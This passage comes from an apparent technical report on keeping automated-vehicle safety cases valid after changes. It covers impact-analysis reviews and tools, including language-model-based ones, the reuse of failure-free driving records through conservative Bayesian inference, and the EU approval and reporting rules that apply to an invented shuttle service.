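*Safety Case Maintenance*, a review by Carmen Cârlan, Barbara Gallina and Liana Soima, covers 65 papers from 2000 to 2020 that describe 26 approaches to keeping a safety case up to date. For each approach, the reviewers asked whether software finds the elements that a change directly challenges, follows the effects through the rest of the argument, and avoids flagging elements that the change doesn't affect. They also asked whether the approach measures the size of the impact, gives guidance on updating the safety case, and comes with a tool.

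Fifteen approaches found the directly challenged elements but did not trace the effects further, and 17 were prone to false positives. Only two measured impact. One calculated the loss of confidence in the argument, though no details of the calculation were given. The other was Jaradat and Bate's sensitivity analysis, which the reviewers consider usable only for hardware.

The approaches also offered little guidance on repairs. The reviewers counted nine that offered none. Another seven included instructions to repeat the verification after a change to the requirements or the design, but no guidance on what to do if the new results were bad.

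The table counts the approaches that the review's summary lists for each kind of change. Many approaches appear in more than one row.

| Kind of change | Approaches, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Modified system document or model | 15 |
| Added system document or model | 11 |
| Deleted system document or model | 10 |
| Modified system architecture | 10 |
| Modified requirement | 8 |
| Modified links between documents | 4 |
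| Modified risk assessment | 2 |
| Modified system parameter | 1 |
| New verification evidence | 0 |
| Modified operating environment | 0 |

The last row matters most for automated vehicles, because it includes e-scooters, rebuilt crossings and everything else that changes outside the company. An engineer had to check by hand every part of the argument that depended on a changed assumption about the surroundings. Researchers have since begun to address this problem, including with two methods from 2022 that start from changed surroundings. Cheng and colleagues tag the evidence for a vehicle that moves to another factory, and Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues analyse the input space of a pedestrian detector.

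The reviewers worked from published descriptions and did not run the approaches themselves. They also judged accuracy only by false flags, so an approach that missed half of the affected elements could still pass their test. False flags remain a problem in newer work. According to *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, one recent approach relies on engineers to inspect the argument and the system and remove false flags by hand.

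### How engineers did the work

The broadest survey of practice is more than a decade old. *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (De la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) covered 97 practitioners from 28 countries, surveyed between November 2013 and January 2014. They worked in 16 sectors, most often aerospace, and most had at least five years or five projects of experience. The respondents were volunteers, many probably from LinkedIn groups on safety, so companies that take safety seriously may be over-represented.

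Even so, much of the work was manual. For changes to assumptions and operating conditions, 68% of respondents did the analysis entirely by hand, the highest share among 14 types of document, compared with 56% for safety cases and 32% for source code. Practitioners therefore had the least help with a kind of change that researchers had also neglected. De la Vara and colleagues attribute the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 to poor management of such assumptions.

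Half of the respondents said they lacked adequate tools in most or all of their projects, and a third often struggled to determine how a change affected safety. Experienced people reported such problems almost as often as beginners.

A safety case refers to most of the other documents, so it should change often, but 29% of respondents said that changes had affected it in few projects or none. Engineers may have written the safety case late, after most changes were over, or the changes may not have mattered to it. But de la Vara and colleagues also suspect that many practitioners were not adequately managing changes to their safety cases. If so, some of those safety cases probably contained claims that the evidence no longer supported.

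*Practitioners’ Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk, 2016) reports interviews with 14 engineers in Sweden and India at one company that makes industrial control systems. Developers there had to complete an impact report before they changed any code, and the reports became part of the safety case. Developers spent an estimated 50 to 100 hours a year on these reports, or roughly one analysis of an hour or two each week.

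The engineers had less trouble with the code than with the requirements, documents and tests that a change might affect, especially tests affected indirectly. Some struggled to see the point of the reports. One had watched newcomers fill in the form merely to move an issue through the process. Another judged his own answers and had no way to tell whether they were right.

Borg and colleagues looked in the company's records for a better way to measure the accuracy of impact reports. They proposed counting how often an engineer had revised a report, on the theory that difficult or inaccurate analyses need more corrections. But many of the revisions only corrected typing errors, partly because the software closed after a few minutes and people submitted their reports in a hurry. This left the company without a reliable measure of how accurate its years of impact reports were.

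### A tool trial with working engineers

Borg also built a tool called ImpRec for this company. It searches old issue reports for problems similar to the current one and suggests documents that engineers listed as affected by those problems. Researchers score such tools by recall (the share of affected items that the tool flags) and precision (the share of flagged items that are affected).

Borg, Wnuk and colleagues first ran the recommendation system ImpRec on 12 years of past reports (*Supporting Change Impact Analysis Using a Recommendation System*, 2016). Its top ten suggestions included about 40% of the items that engineers had listed, but only 5% of its suggestions were on the engineers' list (Borg, *From Bugs to Decision Support*, 2015).

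A fifth of the affected items had never appeared in an earlier report, so ImpRec could not have suggested them however many suggestions it made. Tools that learn from past analyses have this basic limit. The invented shuttle company could use such a tool to find out what a new lidar affects if it had replaced lidars before, but when the first e-scooters appeared on the route, there would be no earlier analysis for the tool to learn from.

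Engineers then used ImpRec in 43 sessions during their normal work. Forty-nine of its suggestions matched items in the impact reports they eventually filed, but the engineers had overlooked 19 of these in ImpRec's list. One engineer thought they probably had not looked past the tenth suggestion.

The engineers also confirmed as affected 29 suggested items that were not in the filed reports. Some of these may not be real omissions, because 12 of the sessions concerned issues that had no finished report when the trial ended. But any real omissions would have counted as false positives in the simulation, which treated the engineers' reports as the correct answer. ImpRec's true precision may therefore be somewhat higher than 5%.

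### Tools that use language models

Recent tools score far higher, though on a different task. In *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis*, Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a description of a change and a list of written requirements, and asked which ones the change affected. Their tool, ProReFiCIA, found 85.7% of the affected requirements when tested on industrial requirements that they had not used to develop it, and an engineer had to review only 3.0% of the list. When the model could also look up background information about the system, it found 95.8% of the affected requirements, and the engineer had to review 3.4% of the list.

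*DRILS* (Etezadi, Darif and colleagues, 2026) tested a successor to ProReFiCIA on requirements for automated parking, driving in traffic jams, and adaptive headlights. Two language models independently proposed affected requirements, using a map of the dependencies between requirements, and a third model chose among the proposals. On average, DRILS had a recall of 87.1% and a precision of 76.3%. ProReFiCIA's precision on the same three sets was 41.3%, so more than half of the requirements it flagged were not affected. The dependency map improved the results modestly, which suggests that the links recorded in a safety case would still be useful to a language model.

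The test sets were small. The parking system had 67 requirements and ten changes, each of which affected about 4% of the requirements. With roughly 27 affected requirements across all ten changes, one more miss would have lowered recall by nearly four percentage points. The requirements came from a university course with industrial partners, and two members of the research team wrote the changes and agreed on which requirements each one affected. Their list is probably more careful than a hurried report, but nobody implemented the changes to check it.

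DRILS used GPT-4o and a Claude Sonnet model to propose which requirements were affected. Much stronger models are now available and would probably score higher.

A harder limit is that both tools read requirements, while much of the evidence for a learned detector consists of images and test scores. A language model could recognise that a requirement to detect "all road users" applies to e-scooter riders, but it would need the test images (E1), or an accurate description of them, to find that they show no e-scooter riders. Research on using language models for safety cases themselves has mostly addressed tasks other than impact analysis. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists generating, checking, formalising and assessing arguments, and finding reasons to doubt them, but does not list impact analysis.

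### The cost of a missed item

An average recall of 87.1% sounds high, but a company needs to find every item that a change makes invalid. If a change affects eight items and the tool has an 87.1% chance of finding each one independently, it finds all eight only a third of the time:

0.871⁸ ≈ 0.33.

Etezadi and colleagues give recall priority over precision because missing an affected requirement can do more harm than reviewing a few extra ones. How far to favor recall depends on the claim at stake. Suppose a company runs a tool with the recall and precision of DRILS on a large safety case after a change that affects eight items. The tool flags about nine items, seven of them correctly, and misses one affected item. A more cautious procedure flags 80 items, including all eight. If each check takes half a day, the company spends about 35 extra days to find one more affected item.

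That would be a waste if the item is a formatting guide, but well worth it if the item is the evidence that the shuttle stops for pedestrians. The company should check an item whenever

p × L > c,

where p is the probability that the change has made the item invalid, L the cost of leaving it in force, and c the cost of the check. With a check of half a day and a cost equivalent to 200 days of work, it should check anything with more than a 0.25% chance of being invalid. For evidence about pedestrians, almost any plausible link to the change would exceed that.

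False flags can also lead engineers to miss correct ones. Engineers who find that 72 of 80 flags are harmless may stop reading them carefully, just as train drivers stop paying attention to a buzzer that sounds too often. The ImpRec users overlooked 39% of the correct suggestions. If ProReFiCIA's users overlooked as many, its best recall of 95.8% would fall to about 59%. They would probably overlook fewer, because its lists are shorter and more accurate, but neither study of language models included engineers using the tool in their work.

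A sensible compromise is to sort the flags by how serious the related claim is, then check every flag on evidence about pedestrians, even the improbable ones, but only the more likely flags on minor documents.

### Assessing the revised safety case

After the company updates its safety case, an independent assessor can look for items the impact analysis missed. This takes a lot of reading, and *LLMs as Judges* describes review as still mostly manual. It cites an estimate that the safety case for an air-traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

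*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026), a paper for the engineering society SAE, proposes a three-stage method for assessing safety cases. Assessors trace the developer's argument to safety cases that experts have already reviewed, and they evaluate the quality of the supporting evidence in a separate, structured process. Wagner has applied the method to safety cases from several developers of automated vehicles, repeating the assessment as development continued.

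One of the reviewed safety cases is the Open Autonomy Safety Case, a template from the consultancy Edge Case Research. Wagner and Cârlan (2024) published its top nine levels in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*. Comparing the shuttle's safety case with a template that included a claim about maps would show that the shuttle's case has no such claim. A template written before delivery robots became common might have the same gap as the developer's own argument, so someone has to keep the template up to date too.

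Wagner and Cârlan also want safety cases to be "live". Each claim would link to the latest version of its evidence, and software would automatically detect the effects of a change. The links would prevent engineers from citing an outdated test report, but would not show whether conditions on the street had changed since the latest one. The framework relies on safety performance indicators to detect that. If an indicator is breached, the company may ground the fleet while it looks for the cause.

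### A trial that is still missing

No published trial seems to have checked whether the evidence flagged by an impact analysis matched the evidence that later proved invalid in a deployed system with learned perception. Existing studies compare a tool's flags with the opinions of engineers or researchers, who may overlook the same things as the tool. Waymo may have some of the data needed for such a check. Its vehicles entered closed lanes again in the autumn of 2026, so it could check whether its June analysis had marked the tests that supported their return to freeways as sufficient.

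A company could run such a trial without waiting for failures. After each change, it would repeat the tests that the analysis flagged and a random sample of the rest. If the earlier results of 59 randomly chosen unflagged tests all proved still valid, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the unflagged results were invalid. A small operator might need several years of changes to collect that many, though companies could pool their results.

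The repeated tests would need new images, because an unchanged detector gets the same score on old ones even if the street has changed. The shuttle company would have to record these images on the route and have them labelled. That costs far more than rerunning a test, which may be why nobody has published such a trial.

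## How much past driving still counts after a change

The impact analysis marked the failure-free driving record (E8) "check" for each of the four changes to the shuttle. The company now has to decide how much that record still counts.

The weighted sum that gave the detector's miss rate also gives the failure rate of the whole vehicle:

overall rate = Σ P(c) × r(c),

where P(c) is the share of encounters that happen in condition c, and r(c) is the failure rate in that condition. Suppose the shuttle fails in one of 1,000,000 common encounters and in one of 10,000 rare ones, such as a person stepping out from behind a bus in low sun. If 1% of encounters are of the rare kind, the overall rate is

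0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99 per million.

If their share rises to 10%, the rate becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 per million. That is about 5.5 times as high, although the vehicle and its software have not changed.

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, criticises safety claims based only on total miles because they treat every mile as equally risky. The usual defence is that the test miles were typical and that future driving will resemble them. Popov considers this difficult to justify and even harder to enforce.

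### Reweighting old results

If the company recorded the conditions of each encounter, it can keep the old rates r(c) and replace the old shares P(c) with new ones. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, suggests that a manufacturer that wants to enter a new area do this by combining its fleet's accident rate in each condition with the mix of conditions it expects there. The shuttle company could do the same when the school opens, if its records distinguish children from adults and the start of the school day from the rest of the morning.

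Reweighting works only if the rates within each condition stay the same. A new lidar may change all of these rates at once, and no choice of weights can correct for that. The conditions also have to be narrow, because the mix of cases within a broad condition can change. "Pedestrian at dusk" covers both a commuter in a light coat and a child in a dark uniform, so its rate may change when a school opens nearby. Narrower conditions reduce this problem but leave fewer encounters for estimating each rate.

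The company knows least about the rare conditions, which matter most. In the example, they cause half of all failures under the old mix of driving conditions and 92% under the new one.

A record without accidents can even raise the estimated accident rate. In one of Popov's examples, a small fleet drives 500 miles in five conditions without an accident. The estimated rate falls in every condition, but the riskiest condition is more common than expected, so its estimated share of driving rises from 10% to 23%. As a result, the expected overall rate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles. These rates are far higher than any real fleet's, but the effect does not depend on their size. An analyst who looked only at the total of 500 accident-free miles would have concluded that the vehicles were safer than expected.

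Reweighting past driving cannot account for a condition the shuttle has never met. When the first e-scooters arrive, the driving record contains no encounters with riders, so it cannot rule out that the shuttle would fail in every one. If riders make up 2% of encounters, the record alone cannot support an overall failure probability below 2%, however many kilometres it covers.

### What a failure-free record supports

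The shuttle has never failed, so the company cannot calculate its failure rate by dividing failures by encounters. It can only work out which rates would make such a record unlikely. The calculation that led to 59 images of scooter riders works here too. If q is the failure probability in each of n independent trials, setting (1 − q)ⁿ to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. With 95% confidence, then, n failure-free trials support a failure probability of at most about 3/n. The four shuttles together complete 36,500 laps a year. A year without a failure supports a claim of at most one failure in about 12,000 laps. A claim of one in a million would take 3 million laps, or 82 years.

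The rule is practical for systems with more modest targets. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) describes how the computer that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor was tested in 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. For 99% confidence the rule becomes 4.6/n, so 4,600 tests would have been enough.

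Bishop and Povyakalo also list the assumptions for this calculation in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. The tests must be independent and contain each kind of demand in the same proportion as real operation, and the testers must be able to notice any failure. There must be more than 100 tests, with no failures.

Changing the vehicle breaks a more basic assumption than the one about proportions, which a changed street breaks: that q was the same in every trial. A new lidar may also make failures harder to notice. If the shuttle logs only the people it detects, it can pass dangerously close to someone it missed without recording it.

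The simple 3/n rule assumes that tests are statistically independent. This was doubtful even before any change, because the shuttles pass the same hospital stop 100 times a day and often meet the same people there. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that Bayesian methods don't need this assumption.

When only the proportions change, Bishop and Povyakalo replace 3/n with

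3 × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ,

where pᵢ is the new share of condition i and nᵢ the number of failure-free tests in it. The condition with the thinnest coverage relative to its new share therefore determines the result. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes. One class gets only six tests because it makes up 0.2% of the expected demands. The tests support a failure probability of at most about 1 in 1,000. If that class grows to 10.2% of demands, the exact calculation gives 40 in 1,000. The 3,000 tests are then worth about as much as 75 tests in the right proportions.

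Running three hundred extra tests of the neglected class in advance would have kept the increase to little more than a factor of two. The shuttle company can take the same cheap precaution by staging encounters that are still rare on its route, such as those with cargo bikes, before they become common.

### Measuring how far two mixes differ

The company may want a single number for how well its old scenarios match the new conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, divide driving into categories and compare the share of each category in the test scenarios with its share on the road. Their example uses two values each for weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed, which makes 32 categories. One of their measures is the total variation distance,

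D = ½ Σ |aₖ − bₖ|,

where aₖ and bₖ are the two shares of category k. It is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. The other, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, uses logarithms to measure how far each mix is from the average of the two.

Neither measure accounts for how dangerous a category is. When the share of rare encounters rises from 1% to 10%, the total variation distance is only 0.09, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.02 out of a possible 0.69. By both measures, the old scenarios still match well, although the failure rate has risen by a factor of 5.5. Both would also give the same values if the share had fallen from 10% to 1%, which would have made the route safer. The company should therefore also calculate the effect on the failure rate, at least roughly.

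The new mix of encounters is uncertain, especially soon after a change, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report an interval. Suppose the company expected 1% of encounters to be rare, but finds ten rare ones among the first 100 on the changed route. If it gives its earlier expectation the weight of ten observations, it estimates a share of 9.2%; with a weight of 100 observations, it estimates 5.5%. The overall failure rate could then be anywhere from 6.4 to 10.1 per million. An interval this wide is a good reason to count more encounters before deciding.

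### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* proposes conservative Bayesian inference for cases where a company has only a total for its old driving, or cannot say how the failure rate in each condition has changed. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the observed driving. Few people could defend a complete prior for a vehicle's failure rate. In the conservative version, an assessor makes a few statements they can defend and reports the lowest confidence given by any prior that agrees with them.

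In the paper's example, a vehicle has driven through autumn and winter in a city without a failure and now starts on spring and summer. The vehicle stays the same. The company wants to claim that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. The assessor makes three statements:

- With 80% confidence, the failure probability in winter is at most 1 in 10,000.
- With 80% confidence, the failure probability in summer is also at most 1 in 10,000.
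- With 90% confidence, the failure probability in summer is no higher than in winter.

The last statement lets winter driving count towards the summer claim. It is based on data showing that adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. The paper does not derive the 90% figure from these shares, so the figure is still a judgement.

The paper reports a confidence of 0.844 from 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter driving. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it only to about 0.899. 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, or roughly eight winter scenarios for each summer one.

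The table shows a worst-case prior, which divides all belief among four possibilities and satisfies all three statements. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) proved in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that a prior of this form gives the lowest confidence consistent with such statements.

| Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer | Before any driving | 200 summer scenarios | 1,000 winter and 200 summer | 10,000 winter and 200 summer |
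|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 72.4% | 84.7% | 75.5% |
| Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 8.6% | 11.2% | 24.5% |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 8.6% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Certain failure | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 10.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Confidence in the summer claim** | | **80%** | **82.7%** | **84.7%** | **75.5%** |

The claim is true in the first and fourth rows, so the confidence in it is the sum of their probabilities. Each failure-free scenario shifts belief towards the possibilities under which it was likely. For instance, the first success in winter rules out the fourth row.

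Since this prior satisfies every statement, the true worst case is at most 0.827 without winter driving and 0.847 with it, so the published 0.844 and 0.899 are too optimistic. The main conclusion still holds, because by this calculation the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones, which is still a small fraction.

### Why more old driving stops helping

Winter driving can show that the vehicle is safe in winter, but it contains no information about summer, so the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse remains. Once the winter record is long, nearly all the remaining doubt is about summer, and the published curve levels off because only summer driving can reduce that doubt.

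In the table, confidence peaks at 85.8% with about 2,200 winter scenarios, then falls as the winter record grows longer. A longer record makes it more likely that the vehicle never fails in winter, and under this prior a vehicle that never fails in winter performs badly in summer. The assessor's third statement allows this because it does not specify in which cases the 10% doubt applies.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the effect with a stronger statement. They call it unconditional improvement. The assessor has to be 90% confident that the new situation is no worse whatever the true failure rate in the old one. Confidence then rises steadily with old driving towards the limit

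φ(1 − ε)ᵐ / [φ(1 − ε)ᵐ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ᵐ],

where φ is the confidence that the new situation is no worse, m the number of new failure-free scenarios, ε the 1 in 10,000 of the assessor's statements, and p the 1 in 1,000 of the claim. With φ = 0.9 and 200 new scenarios, the limit is 91.5%. With φ = 0.95 it is 95.8%, and with φ = 0.85 it is 87.2%. After a long record, the result therefore depends much more on the assessor's judgement than on the mileage.

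Past driving can still reduce testing considerably if this stronger statement is justified. The company needs about 1,730 failure-free summer scenarios to reach 95% confidence in the summer claim without any winter driving, but about 830 with an unlimited winter record.

The same pattern holds for fatal crashes. Salako and colleagues consider a claim of at most one fatal event per 100 million miles. An assessor who is 90% sure that the vehicle is a hundred times better than this needs 75.5 million new miles without a fatality to reach 95% confidence in the claim, compared with 300 million under the 3/n rule. If the assessor is also 95% sure that the vehicle is no worse than before, an old record helps most at about 460 million miles, and additional old miles lower the confidence.

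### When the vehicle has changed

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the same approach to a new system that replaces an old one in an unchanged environment. The old system corresponds to winter and the new one to summer.

Their results show that believing the new system is no worse than the old one gives little assurance until someone tests the new system. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the expected failure probability of the new system is 11%, because it could fail every time if it is worse. Ten failure-free tests reduce this to 0.5%, and 1,000 tests reduce it to 0.104%. More tests cannot reduce it below 0.1%, because the assessor's beliefs don't rule out that the old system fails once in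 1,000 demands and the new one is no better.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that reusing the old system's prior for a new system is optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. Suppose the assessor thought there was an 80% chance that the old system's failure probability per demand was 1 in 10,000, and a 20% chance that it was 1 in 10. If the new system passes 100 tests, a failure probability of 1 in 10 is practically ruled out, so an assessor who reused this prior would conclude that the new system's failure probability is about 1 in 10,000.

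But an improvement may have cut the failure rate in the bad case from one in 10 to one in 500. The new system would then be no worse than the old one in either case, though the bad case would be harder to detect by testing, because a system that fails once in 500 demands has an 82% chance of passing 100 tests. The expected failure probability would still be about 4.3 in 10,000, more than four times the assessor's figure.

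### What could justify the belief for a new lidar

The stronger statement is easiest to defend when engineers add something without changing the rest of the system. Salako and colleagues give the example of an independent safety monitor that can stop the system. The new system should safely handle everything the old one did, so its failures should be a subset of the old one's. Fixing a known defect also supports the stronger statement, though some fixes introduce new faults.

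Building a replacement with better methods supports only the claim that it is probably better than the old system. The replacement may be an exception, or the old system may have been unusually good.

The shuttle's new lidar is a replacement, and its better data sheet only weakly supports even the plain statement, because some detectors did badly with better lidars in the cross-sensor tests. Littlewood and colleagues make the more general point that a new component can be more reliable by its own specification and still make the system less reliable, if the specification does not match what the system needs.

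The company could support the belief better by mounting an old and a new lidar on one shuttle and running both versions of the software on the same scenes. Engineers could then list every person the old version found but the new one missed. If the list is empty after 3,000 independent encounters, such misses occur in at most about 1 in 1,000 encounters. That doesn't prove that the new version is no worse, because the old version's total miss rate may be even lower. But it is much better evidence than a longer range on a data sheet.

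If the company permanently kept the old lidar and let it trigger braking, the new lidar would be an addition, not a replacement. The company could then argue that the failures after the change are a subset of those before it, apart from collisions caused by extra false braking. This would not help the shuttle whose lidar broke, because the manufacturer no longer sells that model.

The assessor also has to put a probability on the no-worse belief, the belief that the change did not make the vehicle less safe. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real case in which anyone had done this. They suggest basing the probability on how often similar changes have made things worse. This takes a long history, which few companies have for changes such as replacing a lidar. If a company has made 20 comparable changes and none made its vehicles less safe, it can be 95% confident only that more than about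 86% of such changes are harmless. It would need 29 such changes to raise that figure to 90%.

### If the belief is wrong

The lost Ariane 5 rocket used an inertial platform, which measures the rocket's motion, from the Ariane 4. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the belief that the new rocket would be no harsher an environment for this platform was misplaced.

Wrongly believing that the old driving record still counts is harmful because the company then runs fewer new tests. Suppose the shuttle with the new lidar fails in one of 500 scenarios, twice the rate the company claims. Its chance of getting through 1,730 scenarios without a failure would be only 3%. If the company relies on a long old record and stops after 830, the chance rises to 19%. After 200 scenarios it is 67%, so the company would probably see no failures and become more confident in a false claim.

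A second, weaker claim can limit the harm if the stronger one is false. Strigini (2025) defends regulators who ask for evidence that seems superfluous once a company has made a stronger case. Suppose the company is 90% sure that the shuttle fails at most once in 10,000 scenarios, but can't say how often it fails if that claim is false. The worst-case failure probability on the first trip is then about 10%. If the company can show that the shuttle would still fail at most once in 100 scenarios, for example because it drives slowly and the cameras work independently of the lidar, the worst case falls to about 0.11%. The benefit shrinks as the shuttle drives without failing, because a few hundred failure-free scenarios would make a failure rate of one in 100 unlikely anyway.

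### Between full reuse and full rejection

According to Salako and colleagues, past operation counts as evidence under IEC 61508 only if the system and its operating conditions are identical. They consider this too strict because small changes rarely ruin reliability, although they can. At the other extreme, a company can combine its old and new driving as if nothing had changed. The table compares these choices for the earlier claim of at most one failure in 1,000 scenarios, with 200 new scenarios and the same 80% and 90% statements.

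| Treatment of the old record | Confidence with 1,000 old scenarios | Confidence with 10,000 old scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Full rejection | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Plain no-worse belief | 84.7% | 75.5% |
| Unconditional improvement | At most 91.5% | At most 91.5% |
| Full reuse | 92.2% | Over 99.9% |

A longer old record makes full reuse both more misleading and more tempting, especially for a company like Waymo, whose vehicles drove almost all of their nearly 200 million driverless miles with older sensors. If a company can defend only the plain belief, full rejection loses little, because the old record adds at most about three percentage points, whatever its length. Rejection wastes evidence mainly when the company has good grounds for the stronger statement.

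Because the rows differ so much, a company may also be tempted to pick the statement that gives the best result. Salako and colleagues call doing so unethical and dangerous. The company should write down its belief and the reasons for it before anyone calculates the confidence.

Popov objects that conservative Bayesian inference is not really conservative if it pools miles from different conditions. In the five-condition example, it gave a slightly more optimistic result than the calculation by condition. But after only two accidents in 500 miles, it was so pessimistic that Popov considers it of little use. The first criticism seems more serious for a changed route, because the mix of conditions has changed. A company with good records of each condition should reweight them for the new mix before falling back on a general belief that the new route is no worse.

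For a new lidar, the company could apply the no-worse belief separately to each condition. Tests with both lidars might support it for adults crossing in clear daylight, who make up most of the shuttle's encounters, but not for children partly hidden by parked cars or for rain. The old record would then still count as evidence for the common encounters, and the company could focus its new tests on the others.

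## What regulations and standards require after a change

The shuttle company cannot decide alone which tests to repeat after a change. The law may require it to notify an authority, wait for a new assessment or report events on the road. Rules differ on what counts as a change, who decides whether it is significant, what must be reassessed and what the company must report. They are most specific about changes manufacturers make to their own vehicles and much vaguer about changes in traffic.

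### Approval in the EU

In the EU, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the requirements for driverless vehicles. It covers automated parking and vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or on a predefined route, so it would apply to the invented shuttle. Nearly all the duties fall on the manufacturer, even if another company operates the service.

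In EU law, point 7.2 of Annex II requires the manufacturer to have processes for managing safety and continued compliance over the system's lifetime. These processes must deal with, for example, wear, "especially for sensors", and new traffic scenarios. But point 7.2 sets no limit on wear, no method for finding new scenarios and no deadline for acting on them.

The rule for changed sensors is much stricter. The manufacturer must describe how it installs each sensor, including the position, the surrounding material and critical tolerances such as the mounting angle. If it changes a sensor or these installation options, it must notify the authority, which then makes a further assessment. The rule does not exempt better sensors, and the cross-sensor tests support being this strict.

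The manufacturer must give a unit a new identification when a new software version changes the unit's function as far as the regulation is concerned. A manufacturer could argue that a retrained detector does or does not meet this condition, because its function is still to find people but it may miss different people than before. Updates must also comply with UN Regulation No. 156, which covers vehicle software updates in general.

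The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its safety management system, the processes it uses to keep its vehicles safe. The certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must report any change that affects the certificate's relevance. The authority then consults the manufacturer and decides whether new checks are necessary. If the certificate expires or the authority withdraws it, the vehicle may lose its approval.

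The regulation does not define "further assessment", but it allows some earlier results to be reused. A manufacturer that seeks a new approval because it has changed the hardware should avoid duplicating tests where possible, with the authority's agreement. Results from an earlier assessment of a simulation may also be reused. After the shuttle's lidar swap, the manufacturer could reasonably reuse the braking tests but not the validation of the sensor model. The regulation gives no criteria for deciding which results remain valid.

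### The shuttle's four changes under the EU regulation

The table applies these rules to the four changes from the impact analysis.

| Change | Main duty of the manufacturer | Who first decides what to test again | Report to the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lidar | Notify the authority of the changed sensor | The authority | When the sensor changes |
| E-scooters arrive | Have a process for new traffic scenarios | The manufacturer, under audit | Within a month if it modifies the vehicle to remove an unreasonable risk, otherwise yearly |
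| Rebuilt crossing | Have a process for new traffic scenarios | The manufacturer, under audit | Yearly, or sooner after a serious event |
| Hazed camera lens | Have a process for wear, and set maintenance rules in the operating manual | The manufacturer, under audit | Yearly, as a maintenance problem |

The regulation lists scooters and wheelchair users among the road users that a driving system may have to detect, so a manufacturer cannot ignore the e-scooters. But the regulation's standard crossing speeds are lower than those of many scooter riders. The vehicle must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h and a cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h, while the rider in the earlier example crosses at 20 km/h. The minimum tests for road users and objects blocking the lane include a scooter only as an example of a fallen object. The authority can ask for additional scenarios,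 but first it has to know that fast riders have become common.

A manufacturer that departs from the standard values must document its own assumptions and support them with in-service data. This is the regulation's clearest link between an assumption and later experience. A manufacturer that keeps the standard values has no equally specific duty, even on a street where those values no longer match the traffic.

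The shuttle with the hazed lens could also pass a periodic roadworthiness test. Inspectors must be able to check the system's failure warning signal and, where the vehicle allows it, verify correct functioning and software integrity through an electronic connection. These checks should reveal a disconnected sensor or altered software. But the shuttle's self-diagnosis did not report the haze, so no warning would appear. The electronic check would detect the haze only if it measured image quality independently of the self-diagnosis.

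### Reports from service

The European Commission sets three reporting deadlines for manufacturers. They must report critical occurrences without delay. These are collisions with the driving system engaged that have serious consequences, such as an injury that needs medical assistance. Manufacturers have a month to report certain other events that they need to remedy, including driving outside the ODD and failing to reach a safe stop. Once a year they must report on a longer list, which includes maintenance and repair problems, with figures per hour of operation or per kilometre.

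The annual report must also show that the manufacturer has found no inconsistency with the safety performance assessed before launch. A manufacturer that takes this seriously will review each year whether the old evidence still describes the fleet. However, a small fleet will almost always appear consistent with the earlier assessment of the most serious accidents.

The regulation's indicative target is one fatality per 10 million hours of operation. If the four shuttles average 15 km/h, together they operate for 14,600 hours a year and would need about 685 years to reach 10 million hours. Even if they were ten times as dangerous as the target allows, they would have only about a 1.5% chance of a fatal accident in any year.

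The annual report is therefore more useful if it includes less serious events. The regulation's definition of a non-critical occurrence is broad enough to include them, since it covers emergency manoeuvres to prevent a collision.

### Planned changes in automated car parks

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) added a more specific duty for cars that park themselves. The operating manual must deal with changes to the ODD during operation and include a process for assessing planned changes. If the owner of a car park wants to move a ramp or add a cycle store, someone must assess the plan. The manual must also assign the roles needed for safe operation and name the people responsible. The amendment does not specify which tests to repeat. The manufacturer remains solely responsible for compliance, no matter who runs the car park.

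The manufacturer also has to specify the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to, and testers place an object of that size in the vehicle's path. A car park operator can then check whether this assumption still fits the surroundings. If a nursery opens next door, for example, the operator can compare the declared size with that of a small child.

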